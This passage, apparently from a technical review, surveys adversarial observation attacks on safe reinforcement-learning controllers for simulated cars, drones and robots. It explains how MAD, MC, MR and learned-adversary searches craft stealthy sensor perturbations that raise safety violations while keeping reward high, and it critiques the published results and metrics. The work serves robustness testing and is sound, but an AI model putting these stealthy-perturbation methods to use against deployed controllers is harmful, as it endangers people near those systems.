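V_c(s) is the predicted future cost from state s, and ξ is a threshold. Liu and colleagues set ξ so that AMAD perturbs roughly the riskiest tenth of states. They reason that an optimal policy incurs as much cost as the limit allows, so it must spend some time close to danger, where a changed action is more likely to break a rule.

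For ordinary policies, AMAD produced a higher mean cost than MAD in three tasks and a lower one in the other three, including both drone tasks. The paper nevertheless describes AMAD as the stronger test. One possible reason for the drone results is that AMAD does not perturb a drone's inputs while it is flying safely, whereas MAD can drive it from a safe state into a risky one.

### Raising the predicted cost or reward

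Maximum-cost (MC) and MR perturbations aim at the two scores directly. In their exact form, MC is the perturbation ν that maximises the policy's expected cost C(π∘ν), and MR is the one that maximises its expected return R(π∘ν). Finding either exactly would mean comparing whole sequences of errors, so Liu and colleagues use critics to choose one reading at a time:

MC: ν(s) = the s′ in B(s) with the largest average Q_c(s, a), for actions a drawn from π(·|s′)

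MR: ν(s) = the s′ in B(s) with the largest average Q_r(s, a), for actions a drawn from π(·|s′)

The cost critic predicts Q_c, and the reward critic predicts Q_r. Both critics receive the true state s, and only the policy receives s′. PPO-Lagrangian does not need critics that score individual actions, so Liu and colleagues trained a pair for these searches.

The search uses projected gradient steps. Because the policy and the critic are neural networks, a program can calculate how the critic's prediction changes when the reading changes slightly. Suppose one coordinate has a true value of 0.30 and ε is 0.05. The car's throttle rises by 0.5 for each unit the reading falls, and the predicted cost rises by 4 for each unit of throttle. The slope of the predicted cost with respect to the reading is therefore −0.5 × 4 = −2.

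With a step size of 0.02, the first update changes the reading by 0.02 × (−2) = −0.04, to 0.26. A second update would take it to 0.22, which is outside the ε-ball, so the projection moves it back to the nearest allowed value, 0.25. The real search does this for all coordinates at once. Liu and colleagues allow up to 200 updates per reading, stop early when further updates make little difference, and report that the search takes less than 10 milliseconds. (The update formula in their appendix subtracts the gradient and names the reward critic for both searches. Both details conflict with their definitions and look like misprints.)

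A gradient search works poorly when the cost jumps at a threshold, as the car's does at 1.5. At a true speed of 1.48, the exact predicted cost has a slope of zero, which gives the MC search no direction. The reward rises steadily with speed, so the MR search lowers the reading by the full 0.05, and this takes the car over the threshold. A trained critic usually smooths such jumps, but not always enough to help the search. On a small physical robot, Fan and colleagues found that the cost critic was nearly flat within the perturbation budget and that following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

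### Why measured costs are lower bounds

By definition, no perturbation can produce a higher expected cost than the exact MC perturbation. Liu and colleagues also prove that an exact MC perturbation always exists and that choosing readings at random cannot improve on it. In their experiments on ordinary policies, however, MR produced a higher mean cost than MC on the Ant's Run task (121 against 66), the car's Circle task (89 against 39) and the Ant's Circle task (81 against 67). On the drone's Circle task, MAD produced a higher mean cost than both. The implemented MC search therefore cannot have found the worst case in these four tasks.

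The main reason is that the critic's prediction, Q_c(s, a), is the expected cost of taking action a now and then following the policy with accurate readings, but during the test every later reading is also wrong.

Suppose a robot has two steps left in its episode. Error A makes it brush against a post, for a cost of 1, after which it is out of danger. Error B has no immediate cost but leaves the robot beside a stairwell. With an accurate reading on the next step, the robot would steer away, but with a second error it would fall, for a cost of 10. The critic for the clean policy scores A at 1 and B at 0, so the MC search picks A and the episode's total cost is 1. The worst case is B followed by the second error. If the route past the stairwell is also a shortcut, MR may pick B for the extra reward and end up with the higher cost.

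Using the clean policy's critic to search for a perturbation is one round of policy improvement for the perturbation, starting from none. If the critic is perfect and the search is complete, the resulting cost is at least as high as the clean cost. Reaching the maximum could take many more rounds, each with a new critic for the policy under the latest perturbation. Real critics also make mistakes, and a gradient search can stop at a local optimum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the two critics. They also tried weighted mixtures of the MC and MR objectives and found no clear pattern in which weights worked best.

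The expected cost under any one perturbation is a lower bound on the worst case, so a cost well above κ shows that the policy is unsafe, while a cost below κ shows only that the policy stayed within the limit under that perturbation. Liu and colleagues claim that a policy that stays within the limit under MC is safe under every allowed perturbation. This is true of exact MC, but their proof uses the clean policy's critic at a step that requires the perturbed policy's critic, so the guarantee does not extend to the search they ran.

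A learned adversary can get closer to the worst case. Once the policy is fixed, choosing perturbed readings for it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with each perturbed reading as an action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trains a second neural network on this problem and rewards it whenever the original policy loses reward. Because the training includes later readings, the network can learn perturbations that cause a failure several steps later.

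The experiments measured only reward, which differed widely between the tests. An ordinary policy for a simulated four-legged robot earned 5,687 without perturbations. A search on an ordinary critic reduced this to 4,934, so a tester who relied on that search would have reported a loss of 13 per cent. MAD reduced the reward to 1,759, and a search on a specially trained robust critic reduced it to 268. The learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way. The learned adversary also produced the lowest reward in the other three tasks.

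The same method can target safety by rewarding the adversary for the cost the policy incurs. Liu and colleagues use this construction to prove that an exact MC perturbation exists. Xu and colleagues note that some earlier studies have modelled finding the worst-case cost as a learning problem. A learned adversary only approximates the worst case, so its result is also a lower bound, though often a tighter one.

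### Errors that persist over time

Random noise produces a new error at every step, and a critic-based search can choose a reading that is 0.05 too high on one step and 0.05 too low on the next. Many real disturbances change more slowly. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wind, which will probably blow in a similar direction from one moment to the next. The error from a badly calibrated sensor is similarly steady.

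Their temporally coupled perturbations limit both the size of each error and its change between steps. If p_t is the error at step t, the two conditions are:

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. With ε = 0.05, the error can then change by at most 0.01 per step, so it takes at least ten steps to go from 0.05 too high to 0.05 too low. Two errors of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε, so the second condition has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε.

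Persistence matters because physical systems average out brief errors. Suppose the car can no longer change speed instantly and instead closes a tenth of the gap between its reading and 1.48 at each step. Under independent random noise of up to 0.05, its true speed typically stays within 0.007 of 1.48 and exceeds 1.5 on fewer than one step per episode on average. If the sensor instead reads 0.05 too low at every step, the errors all push the speed up, and the car is above 1.5 from the fifth step onwards.

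Every coupled perturbation is also an allowed uncoupled one, so adding the second condition cannot make the exact worst case worse. Liang and colleagues report that the coupled search can still find stronger perturbations in practice, because it has fewer options to explore at each step. In their experiments, which measured reward but not safety cost, a robot trained with an earlier robust method stayed upright under standard perturbations but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. This also suggests that uncoupled searches often miss the worst case.

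Xu and colleagues bring temporal coupling into constrained reinforcement learning with a limit that grows during the episode:

ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α × ‖p_{t−1}‖, with α between 0 and 1

Larger errors therefore allow larger changes later, which is meant to represent a disturbance that builds up. How quickly the limit grows depends heavily on α. If the error stays at 0.05, the limit grows by 0.05α per step. With α = 0.1 and a starting limit of 0.01, it reaches 0.10, or 2ε, after 18 steps. Unless the evaluator resets the limit, the test then allows the same sudden jumps as an uncoupled one for the rest of the episode. With α = 0.001, the same growth would take 1,800 steps, longer than any episode in the Run and Circle tasks.

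### What access each test needs

An evaluator who trained the policy can use any of these tests. An outside evaluator may have only the finished controller, or just recordings of it. Fan and colleagues compare the access that different tests require, including several that do not use the policy's critics:

- Specification-guided tests, which Jiang, Liu and Kong presented in 2024, use a written safety rule in a formal language. They need the policy's gradients but no cost critic, so they suit a controller whose rules are clear and whose training networks are unavailable.
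- Behaviour-targeted tests, which Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma presented in 2026, start from recordings of behaviour that the tester wants to induce. An evaluator could use them to check whether sensor errors can make a careful car drive like a reckless one.
- Substitute-model tests query the policy, train a copy on its answers and search for harmful errors on the copy.

The table adds the learned adversary to their comparison. "Extra runs" means running the policy to prepare or search for a perturbation, in addition to the episodes that the evaluator scores.

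| Test | Policy's gradients | Critics | Extra runs | Written safety rule | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | No | No | No | No |
| MAD | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AMAD, MC and MR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Learned adversary | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Specification-guided | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour-targeted | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Substitute model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
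| Demonstration-based | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Temporal coupling has no row in the table because it restricts which errors a search may choose and can apply to any of the searches. Searches that need critics can also be impractical. Fan and colleagues could not run the standard MC and MR searches on their physical robot because its policy had no critic that scored individual actions.

Fan and colleagues devised the demonstration-based test. Its only information about the policy comes from a small set of recordings of safe behaviour (20 episodes in their main experiments) and prior access to a matching environment. The recordings can come from a different safe policy for the same task. Targeted perturbations are therefore possible even when a controller's network is secret, so secrecy is not evidence of robustness.

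Fan and colleagues compared this demonstration-based test with MC and MR on five tasks, with one policy per task and three perturbation budgets each. It produced a higher mean cost than both in 7 of the 15 conditions. In those conditions, a search with full access to the critics missed failures that a search without access to the policy's internals found, which is expected if critic-based costs are only lower bounds. But random noise did better than the demonstration-based test in three of the 15 conditions, so it is worth including even alongside more sophisticated searches.

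## What have the experiments found?

In simulation, small observation errors can push a policy trained without any defence far over its cost limit. The return is less predictable. It rose in some tasks, barely changed in others and collapsed in two. Liu and colleagues published the earliest of these comparisons in 2022, and Xu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues added more in 2026. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested teams of agents that share a task but each have their own policy in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

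The table gives mean results with accurate observations, then with perturbed ones. The perturbed results are for MR perturbations where a study tested them. Xu and colleagues did not test MR, so their rows give results for MC. The rows for Fan and colleagues give results from their demonstration-based test at its largest perturbation budget. Returns and costs are comparable only within a row because episode lengths and scoring differ.

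| Study and design | Task or algorithm | Perturbation | Return | Change in return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: 5 training runs, 50 episodes each | Car-Run | MR, ε = 0.05 | 560.86 → 625.12 | +11% | 0.16 → 184.08 |
| | Drone-Run | MR, ε = 0.025 | 346.10 → 359.01 | +4% | 0.00 → 78.82 |
| | Ant-Run | MR, ε = 0.025 | 703.11 → 714.37 | +2% | 1.30 → 120.68 |
| | Ant-Circle | MR, ε = 0.025 | 186.71 → 232.42 | +24% | 4.47 → 80.59 |
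| | Car-Circle | MR, ε = 0.05 | 446.83 → 296.17 | −34% | 1.32 → 89.23 |
| | Drone-Circle | MR, ε = 0.025 | 706.94 → 121.85 | −83% | 4.55 → 20.01 |
| Xu and colleagues: 10 training runs, 50 episodes each | Ball-Circle | MC | 807.66 → 903.98 | +12% | 7.78 → 76.36 |
| | Ball-Run | MC | 1132.48 → 1208.97 | +7% | 4.55 → 10.59 |
| | Car-Circle | MC | 174.84 → 197.35 | +13% | 0.18 → 25.58 |
| | Car-Run | MC | 813.63 → 881.62 | +8% | 0.00 → 282.00 |
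| Fan and colleagues: 1 policy per task, 50 episodes | MetaDrive (driving) | Demonstration-based, ε = 0.007 | 256.5 → 246.7 | −4% | 0.01 → 11.93 |
| | Drone-Run | Demonstration-based, ε = 0.20 | 1137 → 963.9 | −15% | 0.00 → 256.14 |
| Zhu and colleagues: robot-hand task, 3 of 6 agents perturbed | MACPO | MR, ε = 0.06 | 526.3 → 550.7 | +5% | 66.1 → 117.9 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MR, ε = 0.06 | 618.7 → 641.0 | +4% | 0.0 → 9.4 |
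| | WCMASAC | MR, ε = 0.06 | 632.9 → 652.2 | +3% | 7.2 → 15.8 |
| | HASAC-Lagrangian | MR, ε = 0.06 | 542.7 → 574.3 | +6% | 26.9 → 46.7 |

### Where reward and cost rose together

On Car-Run, MR perturbations produced a cost of 184 in an episode of 200 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The cost varied so little between episodes that high return and high cost must have occurred in the same ones. Most likely, the car took about 16 steps to build up speed and then exceeded the speed limit until the end.

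On Car-Run, MC perturbations led to a return of 624.92 and a cost of 184.04, almost the same as perturbations that seek high reward, even though MC perturbations ignore reward. On Drone-Run, the cost was about 79 in 100 steps under either perturbation. When speeding is the easiest way to break a rule, seeking high cost and seeking high reward can lead to the same behaviour.

The return rose in four of the six tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, though the evidence is stronger for some tasks than others. On Car-Run the increase was four times the standard deviation under MR. On Ant-Run it was 11 points with a standard deviation of 26, which could easily be chance with five training runs. The danger can go unnoticed even if the return does not rise. MC perturbations changed the return by less than 2 per cent on Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, while the mean cost rose to between 66 and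 79.

### Why the return collapsed in two Circle tasks

On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, MR perturbations raised the cost and destroyed much of the return. Part of the explanation lies in how the Circle task pays its reward. Apart from a small robot-specific term, the reward at each step is:

(distance from the centre × speed around the centre) / (1 + distance from the circle)

Suppose the circle has a radius of 10 and a robot moves around its centre at a speed of 1. On the circle, the robot receives a reward of 10 per step. If it drifts 4 units outside the circle, it receives 14 / 5 = 2.8. If both positions are outside the safe strip, each incurs a cost of 1. An unsafe robot can therefore receive a high reward if it follows the circle out of the strip, or a low reward if it drifts away from the circle. In the Run tasks, a robot that speeds toward the target always gains reward.

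On average, the Car-Circle policy took 89 unsafe steps out of 300 and lost a third of its return, which fits the second kind of failure. Drone-Circle is harder to interpret because its return under MR had a mean of 122 and a standard deviation of 160. Results varied widely between episodes, and some episodes may have ended early.

The shape of the reward cannot be the whole explanation, because the Ant's return on Circle rose by 24 per cent. The Ant has the lowest clean return of the three robots on this task, at 187, compared with 447 for the car and 707 for the drone. Perhaps a wrong action pushes the Ant less far off course because it moves slowly, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

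The critic-based search also failed in these two tasks. An exact MR perturbation can never lower the return, because it can always leave the input unchanged, yet the return fell by 34 and 83 per cent. These losses are therefore weak evidence about what a better search for reward would find.

Two other perturbations did find high return together with high cost in these tasks:

| Task and perturbation | Return | Share of clean return | Episode cost |
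|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle, random noise | 404 | 90% | 29.56 |
| Car-Circle, AMAD | 407 | 91% | 21.85 |
| Drone-Circle, random noise | 659 | 93% | 14.26 |
| Drone-Circle, AMAD | 635 | 90% | 29.04 |

These policies incurred roughly three to six times the cost limit of 5 while keeping about nine-tenths of their return. So in each of the six tasks, at least one tested perturbation pushed the cost over the limit without much loss of reward. The claim that MR perturbations preserve the return does not hold in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, but these tasks still show that a policy can earn high reward while being unsafe.

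### Other learning algorithms

The results so far from Liu and colleagues are all for PPO-Lagrangian. The team also tested three other constrained algorithms on the two car tasks, again with five training runs and ε = 0.05. FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, learns from fresh experience, as PPO does. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO reuse old experience, and SAC-Lagrangian also gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. Each cell below gives the return, then the episode cost.

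| Algorithm | Car-Run, clean | Car-Run, MR | Car-Circle, clean | Car-Circle, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 |
| FOCOPS | 509 / 0.0 | 540 / 25 | 304 / 0.0 | 383 / 49 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, randomness weight 0.1 | 545 / 0.3 | 592 / 159 | 414 / 1.0 | 329 / 44 |
| CVPO | 530 / 0.0 | 534 / 14 | 412 / 0.0 | 330 / 52 |

Whether perturbing the inputs raised or lowered the return depended mostly on the task. On Car-Run, the return rose for every algorithm, including three further settings of SAC-Lagrangian. On Car-Circle, it fell for every algorithm except FOCOPS, which had started with the lowest return. The amount of harm depended more on the algorithm, with the safety cost on Car-Run under MR ranging from 14 for CVPO to 184 for PPO-Lagrangian.

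The temptation argument can explain only some of the unsafe behavior on Car-Run. The best safe return on this task is at least about 561, which PPO-Lagrangian earned on clean inputs. Under MR, PPO-Lagrangian and the SAC-Lagrangian setting in the table exceeded that return, and both had costs above 150. FOCOPS and CVPO stayed below it but still broke the cost limit. A safe policy could have earned as much as they did, so they more likely broke the limit because they were driving too close to a rule's threshold.

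Results from Fan and colleagues support this explanation. Their FOCOPS cars drove more slowly on Car-Run, with clean returns of 721 to 794 against 853 for a PPO-Lagrangian car. The slower cars incurred no cost at ε = 0.05 or 0.10 in either the demonstration-based test or the tests that used the policy's gradients. At ε = 0.20, their costs under the demonstration-based test were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. Driving more slowly reduced the return by 7 to 15 per cent but gave these policies a useful safety margin, although they had not been trained to resist perturbations. The FOCOPS policies that Liu and colleagues tested had a cost of 25 at ε = 0.05, so using FOCOPS does not by itself ensure safety.

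Whether MR or MC is more dangerous depends on the algorithm. For PPO-Lagrangian, MR was often more dangerous. For SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, MC produced the higher mean cost in both car tasks at every setting tested. On Car-Circle, for example, CVPO had a cost of 98 under MC and 52 under MR. These two algorithms train critics for individual actions during normal learning, whereas PPO-Lagrangian needed an extra pair for the test. Better cost critics could explain the difference, but no experiment has isolated that cause.

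More randomness during training did not protect SAC-Lagrangian. As Liu and colleagues raised the weight on randomness from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the Car-Run cost under MC went from 42 to 90, 73 and 168. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that a related approach, rewarding randomness and penalising failures, produced policies that remained safe when their actions were noisier than in training. The two results are compatible because random errors in the executed action resemble the variation such a policy was trained with, while an MC search picks the misleading observation the cost critic rates most harmful.

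### What the 2026 experiments add

Xu and colleagues found that MC perturbations raised both mean return and mean cost in all four of their tasks. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that MC raised the return only on Car-Run. The two studies differ most on Car-Circle, where MC cut the return by 44 per cent in Liu's study and raised it by 13 per cent in Xu's. The clean policies' returns also differed widely, at 447 in Liu's study and 175 in Xu's. If both versions of the task are scored the same way, Xu's policy was far below the best safe return, which left plenty of room for its return to rise.

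Large standard deviations make some of these results less certain. On Ball-Circle, where the robot is a rolling ball, the return under MC rose by 96 to 904, with a standard deviation of 595. If all 500 episodes were independent, the standard error would be about 27 and the rise would be convincing. If most of the variation is between the ten training runs, the standard error is about 188 and the rise could be due to chance. On Car-Run, the return rose by 68 with standard deviations below 50, which is convincing under either assumption.

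The clean costs of the ball policies also call for caution. The clean cost on Ball-Circle was 7.78, which would exceed a limit of 5 even without perturbation. For Ball-Run, the paper gives a clean cost of 4.55 with a standard deviation of 6.58. This may be a copying error, because Liu and colleagues had reported the same two numbers for Drone-Circle.

Xu and colleagues' own temporally coupled test affected the return differently. It is designed to lower a combined score, reward minus a small weight times cost, and the return fell in all four tasks, by 7 to 22 per cent. On Ball-Run the test produced a cost of 242, compared with 11 under MC, but on Car-Run it produced a cost of 31, compared with 282 under MC. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would have badly underestimated the danger in one of these tasks.

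Fan and colleagues report the clearest case outside Bullet-Safety-Gym of cost rising while return barely changed. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car incurred a cost of 1 on each step above 10 km/h. Its return was 256.5 without perturbations and 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7 at the three perturbation budgets. The mean cost rose from 0.01 to 7.73 at the smallest budget and 11.93 at the largest, even though the controller included a speed filter on the policy's output. The violations were fairly rare, at about 1.2 per cent of the steps in a full-length episode, and the experiment covered one policy on one map. The cost counted only speeding, because collisions and leaving the road ended the episode without adding to it.

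In Fan and colleagues' Drone-Run experiment, the mean return rose from 829.0 to 963.9 as the perturbation budget grew from 0.05 to 0.20, while the cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. They cite this as evidence that reward can mask worsening safety. But the same policy had a clean return of 1137, which they give only when discussing defences. The return was therefore 27 per cent below the clean level at the smallest budget and 15 per cent below it at the largest. An operator who knew the clean return could have noticed the problem at every budget, and the increase would reassure only someone who compared the perturbed results with each other.

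The way cost grew with the perturbation budget again separates Run from Circle:

| Task | Cost at ε = 0.05 | Cost at ε = 0.10 | Cost at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 1.88 | 58.5 | 256.62 |
| Drone-Run | 8.68 | 65.6 | 256.14 |
| Car-Circle | 80.60 | 96.8 | 124.80 |

In the Run tasks, the cost rose from a few steps to about 85 per cent of a 300-step episode. The car in the earlier speed example fails in the same way once the error exceeds its margin. On Circle, a robot crosses in and out of the strip, so a larger error adds unsafe steps more gradually. A low cost at a small budget may therefore be a poor predictor of the cost at the next budget up.

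Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in teams of agents. In their main task, six agents jointly controlled a simulated robot hand that had to turn an object. MR perturbations affecting one, two or three agents raised the mean return for all four algorithms, by at most about 6 per cent and usually by less than the standard deviation. The mean cost rose in 11 of the 12 cases. Three of the four algorithms already had substantial costs before any perturbation, so the results are stronger evidence that the perturbations worsen safety than that they make a safe team unsafe.

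Agents with accurate observations can partly compensate for misled teammates. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a search that first picks harmful joint actions while allowing for this compensation, then looks for perturbed observations that induce those actions. When three MAPPO-Lagrangian agents were perturbed, the search produced a cost of 21.4, compared with 18.6 for MC, and the return stayed slightly above its clean level. They also found that larger perturbation budgets did not always produce higher costs. Because a larger ε-ball contains every smaller one, the true worst-case cost cannot fall as the budget grows, so a drop in the measured cost means that the search got worse at finding harmful perturbations.

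### Random noise and null results

Random noise was sometimes enough to cause unsafe behaviour, without a targeted search. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it raised the mean cost to 16.7 on Car-Run, 20.5 on Drone-Run, 29.6 on Car-Circle and 14.3 on Drone-Circle, all well over the limit of 5. The return never fell by more than 10 per cent, and on the two Run tasks it changed by less than 2 per cent. Ordinary sensor noise could therefore lead a policy to break safety rules while still earning high reward.

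The two Ant policies were the exceptions, staying within the cost limit on average under random noise, with costs of 2.2 and 4.9. MR perturbations of the same size raised their costs above 80. The Ant's long observations may explain this.

A single demonstration can give the wrong impression of how safe a policy is. On the Car-Circle task, Liu and colleagues measured a mean cost under random noise of nearly six times the limit, which was higher than the cost under AMAD. Yet their published video shows a policy behaving well under random noise on that task, and their description contrasts this with the violations under AMAD, MC and MR.

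Later results with random noise are mixed. Xu and colleagues saw the cost rise from 0 to 54.5 on Car-Run while the return fell by less than 1 per cent, but results on their other three tasks barely changed. Fan and colleagues used a larger ε of 0.10 on four tasks and measured costs of 39.1 on Car-Circle, 34.0 on Car-Run, 11.7 on Drone-Circle and 128.8 on Drone-Run. Without noise, the same policies had costs below 1. On Drone-Run, random noise was about twice as harmful as the demonstration-based test at the same ε.

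In the multi-agent experiments, neither random noise nor MAD produced any cost for MAPPO-Lagrangian, even with three of the six agents perturbed. For MACPO, however, Zhu and colleagues found that random noise on three agents raised the cost from 66.1 to 128.8, more than either MC or MR did, while the return fell by about 5 per cent. A weak effect of random noise on one algorithm therefore does not reliably predict a weak effect on another, even on the same task.

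Perturbations that minimise reward did not harm safety in any task where Liu and colleagues reported them. They cut the return to 265 on Drone-Run, 498 on Ant-Run and 68 on Ant-Circle, and no mean cost exceeded 1.2. However, these three tasks and Car-Run are the only ones in which MR perturbations raised the return. The reported results leave out Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, where high cost had accompanied lost reward. They support the claim that reward-minimising tests can miss danger, but do not show that such tests always do.

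The evidence is also less independent than one would expect from the number of papers. Fan and colleagues took their four Bullet-Safety-Gym policies from the set that Liu and colleagues had released, so they were retesting existing policies. Xu and colleagues trained their own, but with the same base algorithm and suite of tasks. The MetaDrive and multi-agent papers broaden the evidence, although they share two authors.

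*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, the actions or the environment. Its main experiments on constrained algorithms used a simulated walking robot and two methods, CRPO and PCRPO. They added noise to the robot's actions or to the safety cost it received, during both training and testing. CRPO got worse quickly, while PCRPO did better with some noise than without it. Neither experiment trained a policy on accurate observations and then perturbed them, so the benchmark leaves largely open what happens when a robot's sensors degrade after it enters service.

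## How should the gap between reward and cost be measured?

A perturbation can change a policy's cost and its return, and Liu and colleagues give each change a name. Effectiveness is the cost that a perturbation ν adds to a policy π, and stealthiness is the return that it adds:

effectiveness = C(π∘ν) − C(π)

stealthiness = R(π∘ν) − R(π)

They call a perturbation effective if it increases the safety cost, and stealthy if it doesn't reduce the reward. Under a perturbation that is both, the robot becomes more dangerous but appears to work at least as well as before.

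### Added cost and change in return

In Liu and colleagues' results for MR perturbations, effectiveness on Car-Run was 184.08 − 0.16 = +183.92 and stealthiness was 625.12 − 560.86 = +64.26. On Drone-Circle, effectiveness was +15.46 and stealthiness was −585.09. Both perturbations were effective, but only the one on Car-Run was stealthy.

On a chart with return on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis, the cost limit of 5 is a horizontal line. The car starts near the bottom and moves almost straight up, drifting slightly to the right. The drone starts just under the line and moves a long way left and a short way up. Both end above the limit, but someone who saw only return would notice the drone's failure and probably see the car's as an improvement, because its return rises slightly.

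The two definitions leave out the cost limit κ, so a perturbation can count as effective when the cost is far below the limit and as ineffective when the cost is above it. When Liu and colleagues applied MR perturbations to cars trained on MC perturbations, the cost rose from 0 to 0.02 and the return rose by 43. This perturbation is effective and stealthy by the definitions, although the cost was only 1/250 of the limit. On Ball-Circle, Xu and colleagues measured a cost of 7.78 with clean inputs and 7.16 under random noise. The noise was not effective, yet 7.16 would exceed a limit of 5. Added cost is therefore informative only when reported with the cost itself and the limit.

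Both definitions also use discounted values, whereas the published tables give undiscounted sums over an episode. If the car on Car-Run sped from about the 17th step to the 200th, its undiscounted cost would be 184 and its discounted cost, with γ = 0.995, about 111. Discounting can also change the sign of a difference. Suppose a perturbation earns 10 extra points at the start of an episode and loses 20 points 200 steps later. The undiscounted return falls by 10, but the discounted return rises by 2.7 because the later loss is discounted to 7.3. The perturbation therefore counts as stealthy under the definition, even though the table would show a drop in reward. Fan and colleagues avoid this mismatch by defining added cost on undiscounted sums.

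### One-sided and two-sided stealthiness

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, any rise in return is stealthy, however large. A two-sided definition would instead require the return to stay within some tolerance δ of its clean value in either direction:

|R(π∘ν) − R(π)| ≤ δ

Their main reason for the one-sided version is that it is difficult to set an alarm for suspiciously good performance. They add that a two-sided requirement would leave fewer candidate perturbations and make the search harder to formulate. That second reason is about making the search easier and has no bearing on what an operator would notice.

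The table applies both definitions to their results, with a tolerance of 5 per cent for the two-sided one.

| Task and perturbation | Added cost | Change in return | One-sided: stealthy? | Two-sided: stealthy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, MR | +183.92 | +64.26 (+11%) | Yes | No |
| Ant-Circle, MR | +76.12 | +45.71 (+24%) | Yes | No |
| Drone-Run, MR | +78.82 | +12.91 (+4%) | Yes | Yes |
| Drone-Run, MC | +79.00 | −6.48 (−2%) | No | Yes |
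| Drone-Circle, MR | +15.46 | −585.09 (−83%) | No | No |

The fourth row shows a weakness of the cut-off at zero. The MC perturbation made the drone break a rule on most of its steps and reduced its return by less than 2 per cent, but the one-sided definition groups it with the obvious failures. Whichever version an evaluator prefers, it needs some tolerance for small losses in return.

How much tolerance an alarm for high returns needs depends on how much the return normally varies. On Car-Run, the clean return had a standard deviation of only 1.09, so a rise of 64 is about 59 standard deviations, and even a crude check for unusual values would catch it. On Ant-Circle, the standard deviation was 28.65, so the rise of 46 is only 1.6 standard deviations and would hardly stand out in a single episode, although it is larger in percentage terms. These standard deviations pool five training runs,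 so a single policy may vary less and be easier to monitor. An alarm for high returns therefore seems practical in some tasks, contrary to the assumption behind the one-sided definition.

### Episodes that end early

A robot that crashes stops incurring costs. If episodes can end early, a more harmful perturbation can therefore produce a lower total cost. Fan and colleagues deal with this by reporting two further numbers. With C_i for the cost of episode i, T_i for the number of steps it lasted and N for the number of episodes:

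violation rate = (C_1 + … + C_N) / (T_1 + … + T_N)

termination rate = (number of episodes that ended early) / N

A demonstration-based test on Drone-Circle shows why both total episode cost and the per-step violation rate are needed. Mean episode cost rose from 27.2 at a perturbation budget of 0.01 to 54.8 at 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at 0.10, so by total cost the drone appeared safer at 0.10 than at 0.05. But between budgets of 0.01 and 0.20, the violation rate rose from 0.092 to 0.264 per step, and the termination rate rose from 4 to 94 per cent. Episodes that end early have fewer steps in which to accumulate cost. At 0.264 violations per step, a full 300-step episode would have cost about 79.

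For this reason, the cost of 20 that Liu and colleagues measured on the same task under MR perturbations is ambiguous. It could mean 20 unsafe steps in a full-length flight, or a much higher rate of unsafe steps in flights cut short by a crash.

A violation rate can be averaged over steps or over episodes. If one episode lasts 300 steps with 30 violations and another ends after 10 steps with 8, pooling the steps gives 38 / 310, or 12 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the rate within a single episode, and averaging the two episodes' rates of 10 and 80 per cent gives 45 per cent. Pooling gives every step equal weight, so a short episode with a high violation rate has little effect on the result. The two formulas also differ where a step can cost more than 1, as in the Run task under Liu and colleagues' scoring, because the pooled formula then gives the average cost per step instead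 of the share of unsafe steps.

If a crash carries no cost, neither the cost nor the violation rate will reflect it. In Fan and colleagues' driving task, a car that hit something on its fifth step without speeding would score 0 on both, and only the termination rate would show the crash. For their physical robot, they counted every step not driven after leaving the track as a violation. A robot that drove safely for 93 of 300 steps and then left the track would have a violation rate of 207 / 300, or 69 per cent. This stops a crash from looking safe, but gives the same rate to a robot that stayed on the track and drove slightly too fast for 207 steps.

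### Ratios with small denominators

Xu and colleagues state that their training method, TCRL, reduces the safety cost under temporally coupled perturbations by "up to 190.77 times". The number comes from Car-Run, where policies trained on random noise had a mean cost of 34.52 and TCRL's policies had a mean cost of 0.18:

(34.52 − 0.18) / 0.18 ≈ 190.8

This formula divides the reduction in cost by the new cost. Reductions are usually divided by the old cost, which here gives 99.5 per cent. The improvement is real either way, but the larger figure depends almost entirely on the second decimal place of the new cost, which is close to zero. If TCRL's mean cost had been 0.10, the same formula would have given 344, and at 0.30, 114. The standard deviation of that cost was 0.26, and a difference of 0.2 unsafe steps per episode does not matter in practice when the limit is 5.

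The ratio also ranks the tasks in the wrong order. On Ball-Run, TCRL's policies had a cost of 1.56, compared with 241.54 for ordinary policies. This is a reduction of 240 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 34 on Car-Run, yet Ball-Run has the lower ratio, at 154. By the same formula, TCRL's improvement over cars trained on MC perturbations is 100 per cent, although their cost was only 0.36. Both methods were far below the limit, so neither was meaningfully safer. Reporting the two costs and their difference avoids all of these problems.

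### Averages that hide bad episodes

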